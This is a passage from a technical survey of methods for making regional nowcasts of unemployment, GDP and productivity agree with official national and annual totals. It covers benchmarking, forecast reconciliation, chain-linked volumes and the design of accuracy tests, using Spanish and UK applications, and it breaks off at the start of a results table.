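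The adjustment is simpler than Pfeffermann and Tiller's filter. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Frequently Asked Questions* describes it as proportional (pro-rata). Pfeffermann and Tiller had argued against this method because it offers no straightforward way to calculate the standard errors.

Scaling also spreads the survey's national sampling error to every state. If the survey overstates national unemployment by 2% one month, every state's estimate rises by about 2% for no local reason. In 2010 the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) began smoothing its seasonally adjusted state figures to remove false fluctuations. *Local Area Unemployment Statistics*, a chapter of the BLS methods handbook, attributes these fluctuations mainly to noise from benchmarking. Because BLS smooths after benchmarking, the smoothed state figures need not add up to the national total, although the unadjusted ones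 do. BLS imposes a noisy total exactly and then filters out some of the noise that an allowance for R would have kept out.

If a local shock such as a hurricane raises unemployment in one state, the national total rises too, and scaling state estimates to that total could spread part of the increase to states the storm never reached. BLS therefore estimates the shock in the affected state and subtracts it from the state, division and national figures. It benchmarks what is left and then adds the shock back.

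The totals also change. At the start of each year, the Bureau of Labor Statistics revises up to five years of data, using new population figures and updated inputs. It then re-estimates the state models and adjusts them to the revised division and national totals, according to its *Local Area Unemployment Statistics Estimation Methodology*.

For payroll employment, by contrast, BLS does not force the state estimates to add up to the national one. It considers their sum too unreliable because the individual errors accumulate. The preliminary revisions for March 2025 lowered national employment but raised New York's by 109,600 (Fox, 2025, *New York Got Some Good News From That BLS Revision*). Scaling every state down to match the new national figure would have moved New York's estimate in the wrong direction.

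### Fixed or random totals

The two-stage method appeared in a later paper by Pfeffermann, Sikov and Tiller (2014), *Single- and two-stage cross-sectional and time series benchmarking procedures*. In a discussion of that paper, Steorts and Ugarte (2014) asked whether the totals in such methods should be fixed or random. They found it "hard to believe" that the paper's survey totals contained no error, and recommended modelling the totals and the data for the parts together in a probability model.

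They also cite preliminary work suggesting that the two approaches give almost the same estimates when the model is linear and the errors are normal. This is plausible when R is small, as in the monthly example, where the estimates differ by at most 0.32, but it cannot hold generally. If R equals CΣC′, treating the total as fixed moves the nowcasts twice as far as treating it as random, even in a linear model with normal errors.

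Most Bayesian work on small areas still fixes the total. Steorts (2018), in *Smoothing, Clustering, and Benchmarking for Small Area Estimation*, starts from ordinary Bayesian estimates and finds the closest set that satisfies the restriction. "Closest" means the smallest weighted sum of squared changes. Without her additional smoothing step, the result is

z* = ẑ + Φ⁻¹C′(CΦ⁻¹C′)⁻¹(y − Cẑ),

where Φ is a diagonal matrix of weights. This is the least-squares rule with Φ⁻¹ in place of Σ. If each weight is one over an area's error variance, it gives the same answer as the rule with uncorrelated errors. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, but it adjusts only the point estimates, so Steorts has to find their errors by simulation.

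Bhowmick, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Priors*, build the restriction into the prior distribution instead. They start from the Fay–Herriot model, the standard one for small areas:

s = z + e

z = Xβ + v.

Here s contains the survey estimates, e the sampling errors, X known characteristics of the areas, and v the part of the true values that X does not explain. The usual prior allows z to take any value, but the constrained prior gives zero probability to any z that does not add up to the total. Every draw from the posterior therefore adds up to the total, whereas entropic tilting guarantees this only for the mean.

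They construct such a prior by shifting its mean to match the total and choosing correlations that make the weighted sum of v constant. With three equally weighted areas and equal variances, each pair must have a correlation of −0.5. If one area is a point higher than expected, the other two must together be a point lower. With unequal weights, equal variances are possible only if no area has more than half the total weight. US states easily meet this condition, but a country dominated by its capital region might not.

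Bhowmick and colleagues apply the method to child poverty in US states and take the national rate from a supplement to the CPS. They assume that the error in such totals is zero or negligible. This is reasonable for a census count, and they point out that the law may forbid changing one. A national poverty rate from a survey is less certain, so Steorts and Ugarte's objection applies. Because the prior rules out any other total, the credible intervals don't account for error in the benchmark and will be too narrow if that error is not negligible.

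### Regional productivity in the UK

Koop and colleagues treat the total as random in their work on UK regional productivity, published in 2024. They nowcast quarterly growth in output and in hours worked for 12 regions, and subtract one from the other to get productivity growth. For each of the two series j, the restriction is

g(UK, j) = cⱼ + Σ wᵣⱼgᵣⱼ + ηⱼ,

where g is growth, w is a region's share and the sum runs over the regions. The constant c absorbs any average gap, and η is an error whose variance, the R of this restriction, the model estimates from the data. A similar error term links each region's quarterly growth to its annual growth.

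Their data give many reasons to expect such errors. The regional output figures before 1998 measure incomes, and Koop and colleagues had to deflate them with national prices because regional ones did not exist. Scotland and Northern Ireland compile their own quarterly figures, and Scotland adjusts for inflation differently from the Office for National Statistics. The regional and national series have not gone through the same revisions. Regional hours before 1997 are estimated from the number of jobs. The weights are also approximate, because the model uses average shares from 1999 to 2013 throughout.

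The model is a vector autoregression with 30 main variables and seven quarterly lags, again with a prior that shrinks unneeded coefficients. Koop and colleagues also add the number of people claiming unemployment benefits and an index of business optimism as predictors for each region.

The model runs whenever a new UK output figure appears. In mid-August, for example, the UK figure for the second quarter is new, but most regional output figures stop at the fourth quarter of the previous year. The model then makes estimates for three quarters: the current one, which has no UK figure yet; the second, which has only the UK figure; and the first, which has both the UK figure and regional hours. The table gives the RMSFE for productivity growth from 2014 to the third quarter of 2020, averaged over the regions, in percentage points.

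| Model | Current quarter (UK figure unknown) | Previous quarter (UK figure known) | Quarter before that (UK figure and regional hours known) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression for each region | 2.62 | 1.73 | 1.66 |
| No national restriction | 1.37 | 1.93 | 1.00 |
| Restriction on hours only | 1.40 | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| Restriction on output only | 2.86 | 1.40 | 0.74 |
| Both restrictions | 2.79 | 1.59 | 0.72 |
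| Both restrictions, no regional predictors | 2.85 | 1.56 | 0.72 |

Once the UK figures are known, the two restrictions reduce the average error by 18% for the previous quarter and by 28% for the quarter before. All versions of the vector autoregression include the UK figures as variables, so this comparison isolates the effect of the restrictions, which Koop and colleagues could not isolate in their 2018 study. Removing the regional predictors barely changes the errors. Koop and colleagues conclude that the restrictions matter more than regional predictors when the UK figures are known, but not when they are unknown.

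For the current quarter, they describe the restrictions as being of little benefit, but their table shows that the average error for productivity doubles. With both restrictions, the average error falls from 2.30 to 2.09 for output and from 1.91 to 1.82 for hours. Productivity is the ratio of the two, so their errors cancel when they go in the same direction. The averages imply that the correlation between these errors is roughly 0.8 without the restrictions and about zero with them, so less of the error cancels. A forecaster interested in a ratio or a difference therefore has to check its accuracy separately.

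The averages also combine very different regional results. For both earlier quarters, the restrictions reduce the errors in the same seven regions and increase them in the other five: the North East, Yorkshire and the Humber, London, the North West and Wales. For the previous quarter, the error falls from 2.35 to 0.58 in the West Midlands but rises from 1.85 to 2.54 in the North West. Northern Ireland's error halves, which is surprising for such a small region.

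The case against regional predictors is weaker for whole distributions than for point nowcasts. For productivity in the previous quarter, adding the restrictions improves the average CRPS from 0.74 to 0.67, and adding the predictors improves it from 0.77 to 0.67. For output alone, the restrictions clearly help more, improving the score from 0.72 to 0.51, while the predictors improve it from 0.57 to 0.51.

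Koop and colleagues also check whether outcomes fall in each part of the forecast distribution as often as they should. The results are good for most regions, but in several the distributions are too narrow, especially once the UK figure is known. One likely reason is that they estimate the model with a fast approximation that tends to understate uncertainty. With only 25 or 26 quarters per region, the check can detect only large faults.

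Their comparisons show what a stochastic restriction adds to a model with no national restriction, but not whether it is better than an exact one. In one robustness check, they remove the error from the link between quarterly and annual growth and get similar results, but they keep the error in the link between the regions and the UK. Setting the variance of that error to zero as well would show how much allowing for error contributes.

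## Satisfying several totals at once

A forecaster who nowcasts quarterly GDP for every Spanish region must match several sets of totals. The regional figures must add up to national GDP in each quarter, and each region's quarters must add up to its annual figure. Spain's statistical office, INE, also makes national quarterly GDP agree with the annual accounts. Because INE (2025) compiles quarterly GDP from supply, demand and income, forecasts of output, spending and incomes should all give the same GDP figure.

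In principle, the least-squares rule can handle several totals at once, with one row of C for each. But some totals repeat information already in others, and totals from different releases can contradict each other.

### Redundant and contradictory totals

The table shows nowcasts for two regions in two quarters, with the official totals along the edges.

| | First quarter | Second quarter | Official half-year total |
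|---|---|---|---|
| East | 60 | 60 | 124 |
| West | 40 | 40 | 82 |
| Official national total | 100 | 106 | 206 |

If z lists the East's two quarters and then the West's, the matrix is

```
    [ 1 0 1 0 ]   nation, first quarter
C = [ 0 1 0 1 ]   nation, second quarter
    [ 1 1 0 0 ]   East, half-year
    [ 0 0 1 1 ]   West, half-year
```

The first two rows add up to [1 1 1 1], and so do the last two, so any three of these totals determine the fourth. For example, the West's half-year total must be 100 + 106 − 124 = 82. The totals still leave one degree of freedom, because moving a unit of the East's output from the second quarter to the first, and a unit of the West's from the first to the second, changes none of them.

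With 17 regions and four quarters, there are 68 values and 21 totals, one of which is redundant. The 20 independent totals leave 16 × 3 = 48 quantities that only the nowcasts can determine.

As in a state-space model, the forecaster has to drop a redundant total, because otherwise CΣC′ has no inverse. If the totals agree, it doesn't matter which one the forecaster drops.

If the totals disagree, no set of forecasts can satisfy them all. Suppose the West's official total is 83. The regions then add up to 207 but the nation to 206. Elimination, the method taught in school for solving simultaneous equations, detects both redundant and contradictory totals. Subtracting the national rows from the regional ones leaves a row of zeros. The same subtraction on the totals gives 0 = 0 if one of them is redundant and 0 = 1 if they contradict each other, as here. A forecaster who drops a row without this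 check gets an answer that looks fine but misses the dropped total by 1.

Official totals often contradict each other because they are updated at different times. *Combining Benchmarking and Chain-Linking for Short-Term Regional Forecasting* (Cuevas, Quilis and Espasa, 2011) describes an example from Spain. Revised annual national accounts came out in August and were built into the quarterly national accounts at once, but into the regional accounts only at the end of December, so the regional and national figures disagreed in between. Cuevas and colleagues scaled the regional figures to the newer national ones, which in the example would turn 124 and 83 into 123.4 and 82.6. This is reasonable when the national revision is an improvement and nobody yet knows which regions it came from. If both sets of totals contain error, the forecaster can divide the gap between them according to their error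 variances before adjusting any nowcasts.

### Adjusting in one step or in turn

Making the quarters add up for each region and then making the regions add up in each quarter may not satisfy both sets of totals. Suppose the nowcast errors are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1, except for the West's second quarter, where a late survey raises the variance to 4.

| | Nowcast | After the time step | After the regional step | All totals at once |
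|---|---|---|---|---|
| East, first quarter | 60 | 62.00 | 60.80 | 61.08 |
| East, second quarter | 60 | 62.00 | 62.48 | 62.92 |
| West, first quarter | 40 | 40.40 | 39.20 | 38.92 |
| West, second quarter | 40 | 41.60 | 43.52 | 43.08 |
| East, half-year (official: 124) | 120 | 124.00 | 123.28 | 124.00 |
| West, half-year (official: 82) | 80 | 82.00 | 82.72 | 82.00 |
| Nation, first quarter (official: 100) | 100 | 102.40 | 100.00 | 100.00 |
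| Nation, second quarter (official: 106) | 100 | 103.60 | 106.00 | 106.00 |

After the time step, the national total is 2.4 too high in the first quarter and 2.4 too low in the second. The regional step then subtracts 1.20 from the East's first quarter, half of the excess, but adds only 0.48 to its second quarter, a fifth of the shortfall, because the West's second quarter is so uncertain. As a result, the East's half-year total is wrong again.

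The regional step would have preserved the half-year totals if the East's share of the adjustment had been the same in both quarters. *Cross-temporal forecast reconciliation* (2020) describes a procedure by Kourentzes and Athanasopoulos that starts with the time step and uses averaging to restore agreement. In the example, giving the East the average share of 35% in both quarters would satisfy every total, but it would ignore that the West's second quarter is the least certain figure.

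Repeating the two steps also works. The East's gap falls from 0.72 after the first round to 0.06 after the second, and the figures approach those in the last column. If the totals contradict each other, the figures never converge, and the result depends on which step comes last.

A forecaster can get the right answer in a single round by updating the error covariance matrix between the steps. Once the half-year totals are fixed, the variance of the first-quarter error falls to 0.5 in the East and 0.8 in the West, so the East should take 0.5/1.3 = 38% of the national excess. Each region's second quarter must move by the same amount in the opposite direction, and the result is exactly the one-step solution. The error therefore comes from using the original covariance matrix in the regional step, not from the order of the steps.

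Even when all the restrictions are across time, meeting one can break another. *Temporal Disaggregation of GDP* (2025) estimates monthly growth with machine learning, then adjusts the estimates to match published quarterly growth with the smallest sum of squared changes. It uses the five-month weights from the first section, so the weights for neighbouring quarters overlap by two months. Adjusting the months only to raise one quarter's growth by a point would also raise the previous quarter's by 4/19, or 0.21 points. The algorithm avoids this by matching all quarters at once.

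### Forecasting the totals as well

Before an official total appears, forecasters often have a separate forecast of it, perhaps from a national model with better data than the regional ones. Forecast reconciliation adjusts the forecasts of the totals and the parts together until they agree. Let x stack the totals on top of the parts, and let B = [I −C], so that Bx = 0 means every total equals the sum of its parts. If W is the error covariance matrix of all the forecasts, the reconciled forecasts are

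x* = x̂ − WB′(BWB′)⁻¹Bx̂.

This is the least-squares rule again, with zeros in place of the official totals. *FoReco and FoRecoML* (Girolimetto, Rombouts and colleagues, 2026) presents software that applies the rule across regions, across time or both at once. *Dynamic Mortality Forecasting via Mixed-Frequency State-Space Models* (2026) applies it across time to make monthly forecasts of deaths agree with annual ones.

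Suppose the forecasts are 102 for the nation, 60 for the East and 40 for the West, with uncorrelated errors and variances of 2, 1 and 3. The national forecast exceeds the sum of the regional forecasts by 2, and this gap has a variance of 6. The national forecast contributes a third of that variance, so it falls by a third of the gap, to 101.33. By the same rule, the East's forecast rises to 60.33 and the West's to 41. A stochastic restriction with R = 2 would give the same regional forecasts, but reconciliation also improves the forecast of the total.

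When the office publishes the total, its error variance drops to zero and it can no longer be adjusted. If the figure is 102, the regional estimates take the whole adjustment and rise to 60.5 and 41.5. If it is 101.33, they stay at 60.33 and 41 because they already add up to it.

*Hierarchical Forecast Reconciliation on Networks* (2025) states the much broader rule that reconciled figures remain optimal whenever a new forecast is closer to its reconciled value than the old one was. This cannot be right for squared errors. If a new national forecast of 101.33 replaced the forecast of 102 and had the same variance of 2, the gap would shrink to 1.33 and the reconciled total would fall again, to 100.89. A forecaster therefore has to recalculate after every new forecast, even one that is closer to the reconciled value.

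Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022) show in *Optimal reconciliation with immutable forecasts* how to fix any chosen values, at different levels of a hierarchy, while the rest adjust. They designed the method for forecasts that managers do not want changed, but it works equally well for published figures. The fixed values must be able to vary independently. If X = Y + Z, one can fix any two of the three but not all of them. The four totals along the edges of the two-by-two table fail this condition, so the forecaster fixes three, and the fourth then matches its published value if the official figures are consistent. The FoReco software includes this option for systems that combine regions and time, so it is practical for a quarter in which some figures are already published.

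*Online forecast reconciliation using linear models* (2026) estimates the adjustment from a continuing stream of data. Because the latest forecasts and observations refer to different dates, the method first matches old forecasts with the outcomes they were meant to predict. This helps keep the weights up to date, whereas fixing values deals with a quarter for which only some figures have been published. *Nonlinear Probabilistic Forecast Reconciliation* (2026) extends the adjustment of whole distributions to restrictions other than sums, such as ratios.

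### GDP from income, expenditure and output

Regions and nation form a tree, with each part belonging to one total. GDP is more complicated because it can be broken down separately by income and by expenditure. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo (2023), in *Point and probabilistic forecast reconciliation for general linearly constrained multiple time series*, treat any such system as equations of the form Bx = 0, whether or not it forms a tree.

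In their small example, a total X equals both A₁ + A₂ + B and C + D. There is no natural "bottom" level, so they divide the variables into free ones and those that the free ones determine. If A₂, B, C and D are free, then X is C + D and A₁ is C + D − A₂ − B. In a large system, a computer can find a valid division by elimination or the related QR decomposition, both of which also remove redundant equations.

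Girolimetto and Di Fonzo's euro-area application shows why this is useful. It covers GDP from the output, income and expenditure sides for 19 countries and the euro area as a whole, and the full system has 361 equations in 720 variables. Some equations are redundant, which is easy to overlook, because if income equals expenditure in every country, the two must also be equal for the euro area. Removing empty variables and redundant equations leaves 358 restrictions on 669 series. Five of the countries also publish a "statistical discrepancy", an item that absorbs the gap between their measurements of GDP.

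They forecast each series from its own past, up to four quarters ahead, and then reconcile the forecasts with three versions of W. The first gives every series the same variance, the second uses only estimated variances, and the third adds covariances but shrinks them towards zero. The table shows the percentage by which reconciliation reduced the mean squared error, so a negative number means it made the forecasts worse.

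| | Equal variances | Estimated variances | Variances and shrunken covariances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian GDP, one quarter ahead | 4.6 | 1.1 | 4.8 |
| Australian GDP, four quarters ahead | 7.9 | 13.2 | 10.8 |
| Euro-area system: GDP | 14.0 | 41.1 | 21.6 |
| Euro-area system: Germany, all series | 15.0 | 20.6 | 25.0 |
| Euro-area system: Luxembourg, all series | below −30 | 6.6 | −10.3 |
| Euro-area system: Greece, all series | below −30 | 1.5 | below −30 |

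The 41.1% reduction for GDP corresponds to a 23% lower RMSFE, which is a large gain for a calculation that uses no new data. But the gain depends on W. With equal variances, the forecasts get worse for 13 of the 19 countries, and for 12 of them the squared error rises by more than 30%. This is probably because equal variances make a gap in the euro-area total change Malta's figures by as many euros as Germany's, even though Malta's economy is far smaller. FoReco uses equal variances by default because they require no record of past errors. Users with countries or regions of very different sizes should therefore change the setting.

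Reconciling with estimated variances improves the point forecasts for all 19 countries. Adding covariances increases the gain for six of them, including Germany, but reduces it for the other 13. For five of those 13, the forecasts become less accurate than before reconciliation. This is unsurprising, because W has about 224,000 distinct entries to estimate from 80 quarters of data.

Girolimetto and Di Fonzo test the Australian system, which has 95 series and 33 restrictions, from 94 starting dates. Four quarters ahead, using estimated variances, the squared error for GDP falls by 9.3% with the income-side restrictions alone, 11.8% with the expenditure-side restrictions alone and 13.2% with both. But more restrictions do not help every series. One quarter ahead, with shrunken covariances, the gain for the income-side series drops from 10.55% to 8.85% when the expenditure side is added. The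 forecast distributions for GDP improve less than the point forecasts, and with shrunken covariances their CRPS is slightly worse at all four horizons.

These gains may overstate what a nowcaster can expect. *Hierarchical forecasting* (2026) points out that almost all tests of reconciliation start from forecasts that use only each series' own history. Reconciliation adds information from the other series. It improves a regional nowcast less if the nowcast already uses national data.

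### Why chain-linked volumes do not add up

The examples so far assume that the parts add up to the total. In most real GDP figures they do not, because statistical offices measure growth with prices they update every year and then link the annual growth rates into a chain.

Suppose the East and the West each produce 50 in year 0. The East's output grows by 10% in each of the next two years, and the West's does not grow. National growth in year 1 is 0.5 × 10% = 5%. The East's prices fall during year 1, which reduces its share of output at current prices to 40%, so national growth in year 2 is 0.4 × 10% = 4%.

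| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 in year-1 prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| East | 50 | 55 | 60.5 | 44 |
| West | 50 | 50 | 50.0 | 60 |
| Sum of the regions | 100 | 105 | 110.5 | 104 |
| Nation | 100 | 105 | 109.2 | 104 |

In year 2 the regions' chained volumes add up to 1.3 more than the nation's, although every figure is correct. The East's chained volume still reflects the high prices of year 0, while the national figure gives the East's latest growth a smaller weight. Forcing the regions to add up to 109.2 would lower them by 1.2% for no reason.

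The usual remedy is to convert everything into the previous year's prices, impose the restriction there, and convert back. The last column shows that the figures then add up. For quarterly data, Cuevas and colleagues write the restriction as

yₜ/Y = Σ wⱼ zⱼₜ/Zⱼ,

where yₜ is national GDP in quarter t, zⱼₜ is region j's GDP, Y and Zⱼ are their quarterly averages for the previous year, and wⱼ is the region's share of that year's GDP at current prices. In the example this gives 1.04 = 0.4 × 1.1 + 0.6 × 1. The equation is exact for the method common in the European Union, which values output at the previous year's prices. The United States averages growth at old and new prices, so for US figures it is only an approximation.

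### Quarterly GDP for Spain's regions

On 30 October, INE's flash estimate put Spain's annual growth at 2.7% in the third quarter of 2026 (Europa Press, *El PIB creció un 0,6% en verano, una décima menos*, 2026). Eleven days later, the fiscal watchdog AIReF estimated growth of 3.4% in the Balearic Islands (Europa Press, *El PIB de Baleares crece un 3,4% internual en el tercer trimestre*, 2026) and 2.6% in Murcia (Europa Press, *La AIReF estima que el PIB de la Región ha crecido*, 2026). AIReF updates these regional estimates every quarter.

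Cuevas, Quilis and Espasa (2015), in *Quarterly Regional GDP Flash Estimates by Means of Benchmarking and Chain Linking*, had shown how to produce such figures soon after the national one. Their 2011 working paper, revised in 2013, gives the details. The inputs are annual GDP for 17 regions and for Ceuta and Melilla combined, quarterly national GDP, and up to nine monthly indicators per region, such as exports, industrial production and turnover in services. The method has three steps:

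1. Seasonally adjust the indicators, forecast any missing months and combine the indicators into one index for each region.
2. Use Chow and Lin's regression, or Fernández's version of it, to divide each region's annual GDP into quarters and extend it beyond the last annual figure.
3. Convert the results into the weighted ratios wⱼzⱼₜ/Zⱼ and adjust them to the national quarters and the regional years together, with a multi-region version of Denton's method. Then convert them back into volumes.

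Rojo-García and Sanz-Gómez object that Cuevas and colleagues solve the time and regional problems separately, and so do not ensure that the final figures satisfy every restriction. The example with the East and the West shows that separate solutions can leave some restrictions unmet. But the criticism does not apply to the working paper, because its third step includes both sets of totals. The printed formula has a different flaw. Its totals include one redundant restriction for every complete year, so the inverse it requires does not exist. The formula can be used only if the user drops the redundant rows or substitutes a generalised inverse.

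A more serious weakness is how the third step divides a national discrepancy. As printed, it gives the same weight to changes in every region's weighted ratio, so each of the 18 areas takes an equal share. This preserves the annual totals but adjusts small regions disproportionately. If the regions fall short of the nation by 0.18% of national GDP, each area rises by 0.01% of national GDP. That is 0.05% of output in a region that produces a fifth of the total and 1% in a region that produces a hundredth. Error variances from the second step's regression could have set better shares, but the third step does not use them. Cuevas and colleagues find that the indicators mattered more than the final adjustment in both Catalonia and tiny La Rioja, so the discrepancies in their data were probably small.

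Rojo-García and Sanz-Gómez propose a single Bayesian model instead. It estimates the quarterly figures for all regions but one, except for the last quarter of each complete year, and derives the rest from the official totals. Every restriction then holds by construction and none is redundant. The model can also use several indicators for each region without merging them, and gives a margin of error for each estimate. With so few data, though, the results depend heavily on the prior distributions, as the two researchers acknowledge for macroeconomic studies in general.

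The evidence on the accuracy of the Spanish estimates is thin. Cuevas and colleagues report that the correlation between each region's index and its estimated quarterly growth ranges from 0.63 in La Rioja to 0.85 in Madrid. But they built the GDP estimates from those same indices, so the method would produce a high correlation even if the indices tracked regional output poorly. The annual regional accounts allow a fairer test. A forecaster could add up the four flash estimates made for each year and compare each region's implied growth with the figure that INE later published, and with the simple guess that every region grew at the national rate.

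## When imposing a total makes nowcasts more accurate

Whether imposing an official total makes nowcasts more accurate depends on how the method divides the discrepancy among them. An adjustment can reduce the combined error of a set of nowcasts and still make some of them less accurate.

### What can be proved

Suppose the official total is exact and is the simple sum of n parts. Let e₁ to eₙ be the errors of the unrestricted nowcasts and d the discrepancy, which is the sum of those errors. An equal split adds d/n to every nowcast, so the new sum of squared errors is

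Σ(eᵢ − d/n)² = Σeᵢ² − d²/n.

The sum of squared errors therefore falls by d²/n every time, even if the nowcasts are biased and the forecaster knows nothing about Σ. *Optimal Forecast Reconciliation with Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) explains such results geometrically. The values that satisfy the restriction form a flat surface that contains the truth, and an equal split moves the nowcasts to the nearest point on it. By Pythagoras's theorem, the original squared error equals the squared adjustment plus the remaining squared error.

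This guarantee covers only the sum of the error variances. Suppose the nowcasts for two regions, A and B, are unbiased and have independent errors e₁ and e₂, with variances of 1 and 9. If the gap between the sum of the nowcasts and the official total is split equally, A's error becomes e₁ − (e₁ + e₂)/2 = (e₁ − e₂)/2, which has a variance of (1 + 9)/4 = 2.5. B's error has the same size and the opposite sign. The variances add up to 5 instead of 10, but A's rises from 1 to 2.5 because its error now includes half of B's, which is typically larger.

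With the true Σ, the least-squares rule gives A a tenth of the discrepancy and B nine tenths. A's error becomes 0.9e₁ − 0.1e₂, with a variance of 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.9, and B's variance is also 0.9. Both nowcasts improve. For a single total, the rule lowers each nowcast's error variance by

(covariance with the discrepancy)² / (variance of the discrepancy),

which is 1/10 for A and 81/10 for B. This can't be negative, so no nowcast's expected squared error rises. Wickramasuriya (2021), in *Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches*, proves the equivalent result for totals that are themselves forecasts. *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* (2024) shows for a related method that the same kind of adjustment minimises the error variance of every series, as well as their sum.

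The second guarantee holds only on average. If the errors are normally distributed, A's nowcast moves further from the truth in about 45% of quarters, and B's in about 19%. Suppose A's nowcast is 3 too low and B's is exactly right. The rule adds 0.3 to A's nowcast and 2.7 to B's. This raises the sum of squared errors from 9 to 14.6, whereas an equal split would have lowered it to 4.5.

Growth rates need extra care because they enter the national figure with weights. Suppose one region produces 90% of output and the other 10%, and their errors are 1 and −1 percentage points. The discrepancy is 0.8. Adding 0.8 to both nowcasts satisfies the restriction but raises the sum of squared errors from 2 to 3.28. The nearest-point adjustment, which is proportional to the weights, adds 0.88 to the large region's nowcast and 0.10 to the small one's, and lowers the sum to 1.22.

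### How the guarantees fail

The table shows what happens to regions A and B. The forecaster gives A a tenth of the discrepancy in every row except the second, where a wrong Σ leads to an equal split.

| Problem | A: expected squared error before | B: before | A: after | B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 9.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Forecaster thinks the variances are equal | 1.00 | 9.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
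| B's nowcast is 5 too low on average | 1.00 | 34.00 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Total has an error variance of 20 | 1.00 | 9.00 | 1.10 | 17.10 |
| A structural break swaps the variances | 9.00 | 1.00 | 7.30 | 7.30 |

A badly estimated Σ does the most harm to the nowcasts that were already the most accurate. A nowcast improves on average if its weight is between zero and twice the correct weight. For A, the upper limit is 0.2, which corresponds to an estimated variance ratio of 4 when the true ratio is 9. With eight past errors for each region, the estimated ratio would fall below 4 about 14% of the time, and with 20 errors, about 4% of the time. B's upper limit is 1.8, so B improves on average under any split with weights between zero and one.

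With more regions, the forecaster also has to estimate covariances. Girolimetto and Di Fonzo write the usual compromise as

λ × (variances only) + (1 − λ) × (full estimated matrix),

where λ is between 0 and 1. This keeps the variances and shrinks every covariance by the same proportion. They estimate the matrix from a model's errors on the data used to fit it. A nowcaster with a record of past nowcasts should use those errors instead, because models usually fit old data better than they predict new data.

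Bias spreads in the same way as random error. If B's nowcast is 5 too low on average, the adjustment adds an average of 0.5 to A's nowcast each quarter and leaves it slightly less accurate than before. The forecaster can correct this by first subtracting B's average past error. Failing that, the forecaster can replace B's variance of 9 with its average squared error of 9 + 25 = 34. A's weight then falls to 1/35 and its expected squared error to 0.97, so imposing the total again makes both regions' nowcasts more accurate.

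Some adjustments introduce bias. *Conformal Prediction for Hierarchical Data* (2024) shows that a linear adjustment preserves unbiasedness only if it leaves nowcasts unchanged when they already add up to the total. Splitting the total by fixed historical shares does not meet this condition. If the nowcasts are 63 and 37 and the official total is 100, shares of 60% and 40% would still change them to 60 and 40. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method for holding some values fixed does preserve unbiasedness.

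An error in the total harms both kinds of adjustment. An equal split raises the sum of squared errors whenever the published total is further from the truth than the sum of the nowcasts was. As before, the least-squares weights improve accuracy only if the total's error variance is below that of the implied total, which is 10 here.

After a structural break, the old Σ may assign most of the discrepancy to the wrong region. In the last row of the table, B's nowcast was more accurate, but the rule still gives it nine tenths of the discrepancy. The compatibility test would not detect the problem, because the variance of the discrepancy is still 10. An equal split would have given each region an error variance of 2.5, as it did before the break, so it is a reasonable choice when a forecaster has little idea which nowcasts are reliable.

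Outside information may be particularly useful after a structural break, because a model's coefficients are estimated from past data. Ganics and Odendahl (2019), in *Bayesian VAR Forecasts, Survey Information and Structural Change in the Euro Area*, use tilting and soft conditioning to bring a survey of professional forecasters into a euro-area model. Because the survey gives expectations one and two years ahead, they restrict the forecast path over several quarters jointly. They report significantly better point and density forecasts.

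Both guarantees also require the official figure to be a sum or an average of the values being nowcast. If it is a product, such as price times volume, the values that match it lie on a curve, and the point on the curve nearest to the nowcasts can be further from the truth than the nowcasts themselves. Suppose the product must equal 1 and the nowcasts are 2 and 2. The nearest point is 1 and 1. If the true values are 4 and 0.25, adjusting the nowcasts to that point raises the sum of squared errors from 7.1 to 9.6.

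*Nonlinear reconciliation* (2025) gives conditions under which moving a forecast to the nearest point on a curve is guaranteed to make it more accurate. In its simulations, only some forecasts met these conditions, and fewer did when the restriction was strongly curved. Adjusting only when the estimated probability of an improvement was high enough gave lower errors than always or never adjusting. Most such curves are almost straight over the small errors typical of quarterly growth, so the problem is more serious for volatile series.

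### Building a fair test

A test of whether imposing an official total improves nowcasts should use a comparison model that has the same total. Otherwise, as in the UK tilting study, the test may show only that the total is informative, which is rarely in doubt. The comparison model could include the national figure as an ordinary predictor, apply the least-squares rule to simpler nowcasts, or assign national growth to every region.

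The test should also score only the parts. Imposing the total makes its error zero by construction, so including it makes the method look better than it is. In the example of A and B with an equal split, the average squared error of the two regions falls by half, from 5 to 2.5. Including the nation makes the fall look like 75%, from 6.7 to 1.7. A's squared error more than doubles, which neither average shows, so the results for each part matter as well.

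Each nowcast should use the data vintage available on its date. Many studies instead take today's revised data and delete whatever had not been published by that date. This respects the release calendar but gives the model better figures than anyone had at the time. It may also exaggerate the benefit of imposing restrictions, if revisions have brought the regional and national figures closer together.

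The forecaster must also decide whether to predict the first published figure or a revised one. US growth in the third quarter of 2026 was revised from 3.4% to 4.3%. State nowcasts tied to the first figure would be 0.9 points too low on average against state data consistent with the revised figure, though they might still be good predictions of state data consistent with the first.

Finally, the test needs enough quarters of data. If the errors are normal and independent over time, B's improvement from 9 to 0.9 would be twice its standard error after about ten quarters, while A's improvement from 1 to 0.9 would take about 150 quarters to reach that level. A study can therefore easily show that a total helps poorly measured regions, but it will rarely have enough data to show that it helps well-measured ones.

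### Extra regional data before and after the UK figure

Imposing a total may also make other data less useful. Koop, McIntyre and colleagues (2023) study this for quarterly output growth in the UK's 12 regions in *Incorporating Short Data into Large Mixed-Frequency VARs for Regional Nowcasting*. They use regional statistics with short histories, such as payroll employment from July 2014 and value added tax (VAT) turnover from 2012, alongside longer series such as house prices.

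Their basic model is a vector autoregression with 17 variables: growth in each of the 12 regions and in the UK, and UK inflation, interest rates, the exchange rate and oil price inflation. As in their productivity study, an approximate restriction links regional growth to UK growth. For each region, the larger models add a few factors that summarise its indicators.

The indicators start at different dates, so Koop and colleagues try three ways of filling in the missing early values. One method extracts factors from the few series that cover the whole period, fills the gaps in the other series by regressing them on those factors, and then extracts the factors again from the completed data. All three methods give nearly the same accuracy.

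They run the models whenever a new UK figure appears, as in the productivity study. The table gives the RMSFE in percentage points, averaged over the regions, from the second quarter of 2014 to the fourth quarter of 2021. Scotland and Northern Ireland publish their figures sooner, so the last column covers only the other ten regions.

| Model | Current quarter (no UK figure yet) | Previous quarter (UK figure published) | Quarter before that (UK figure published) |
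|---|---|---|---|
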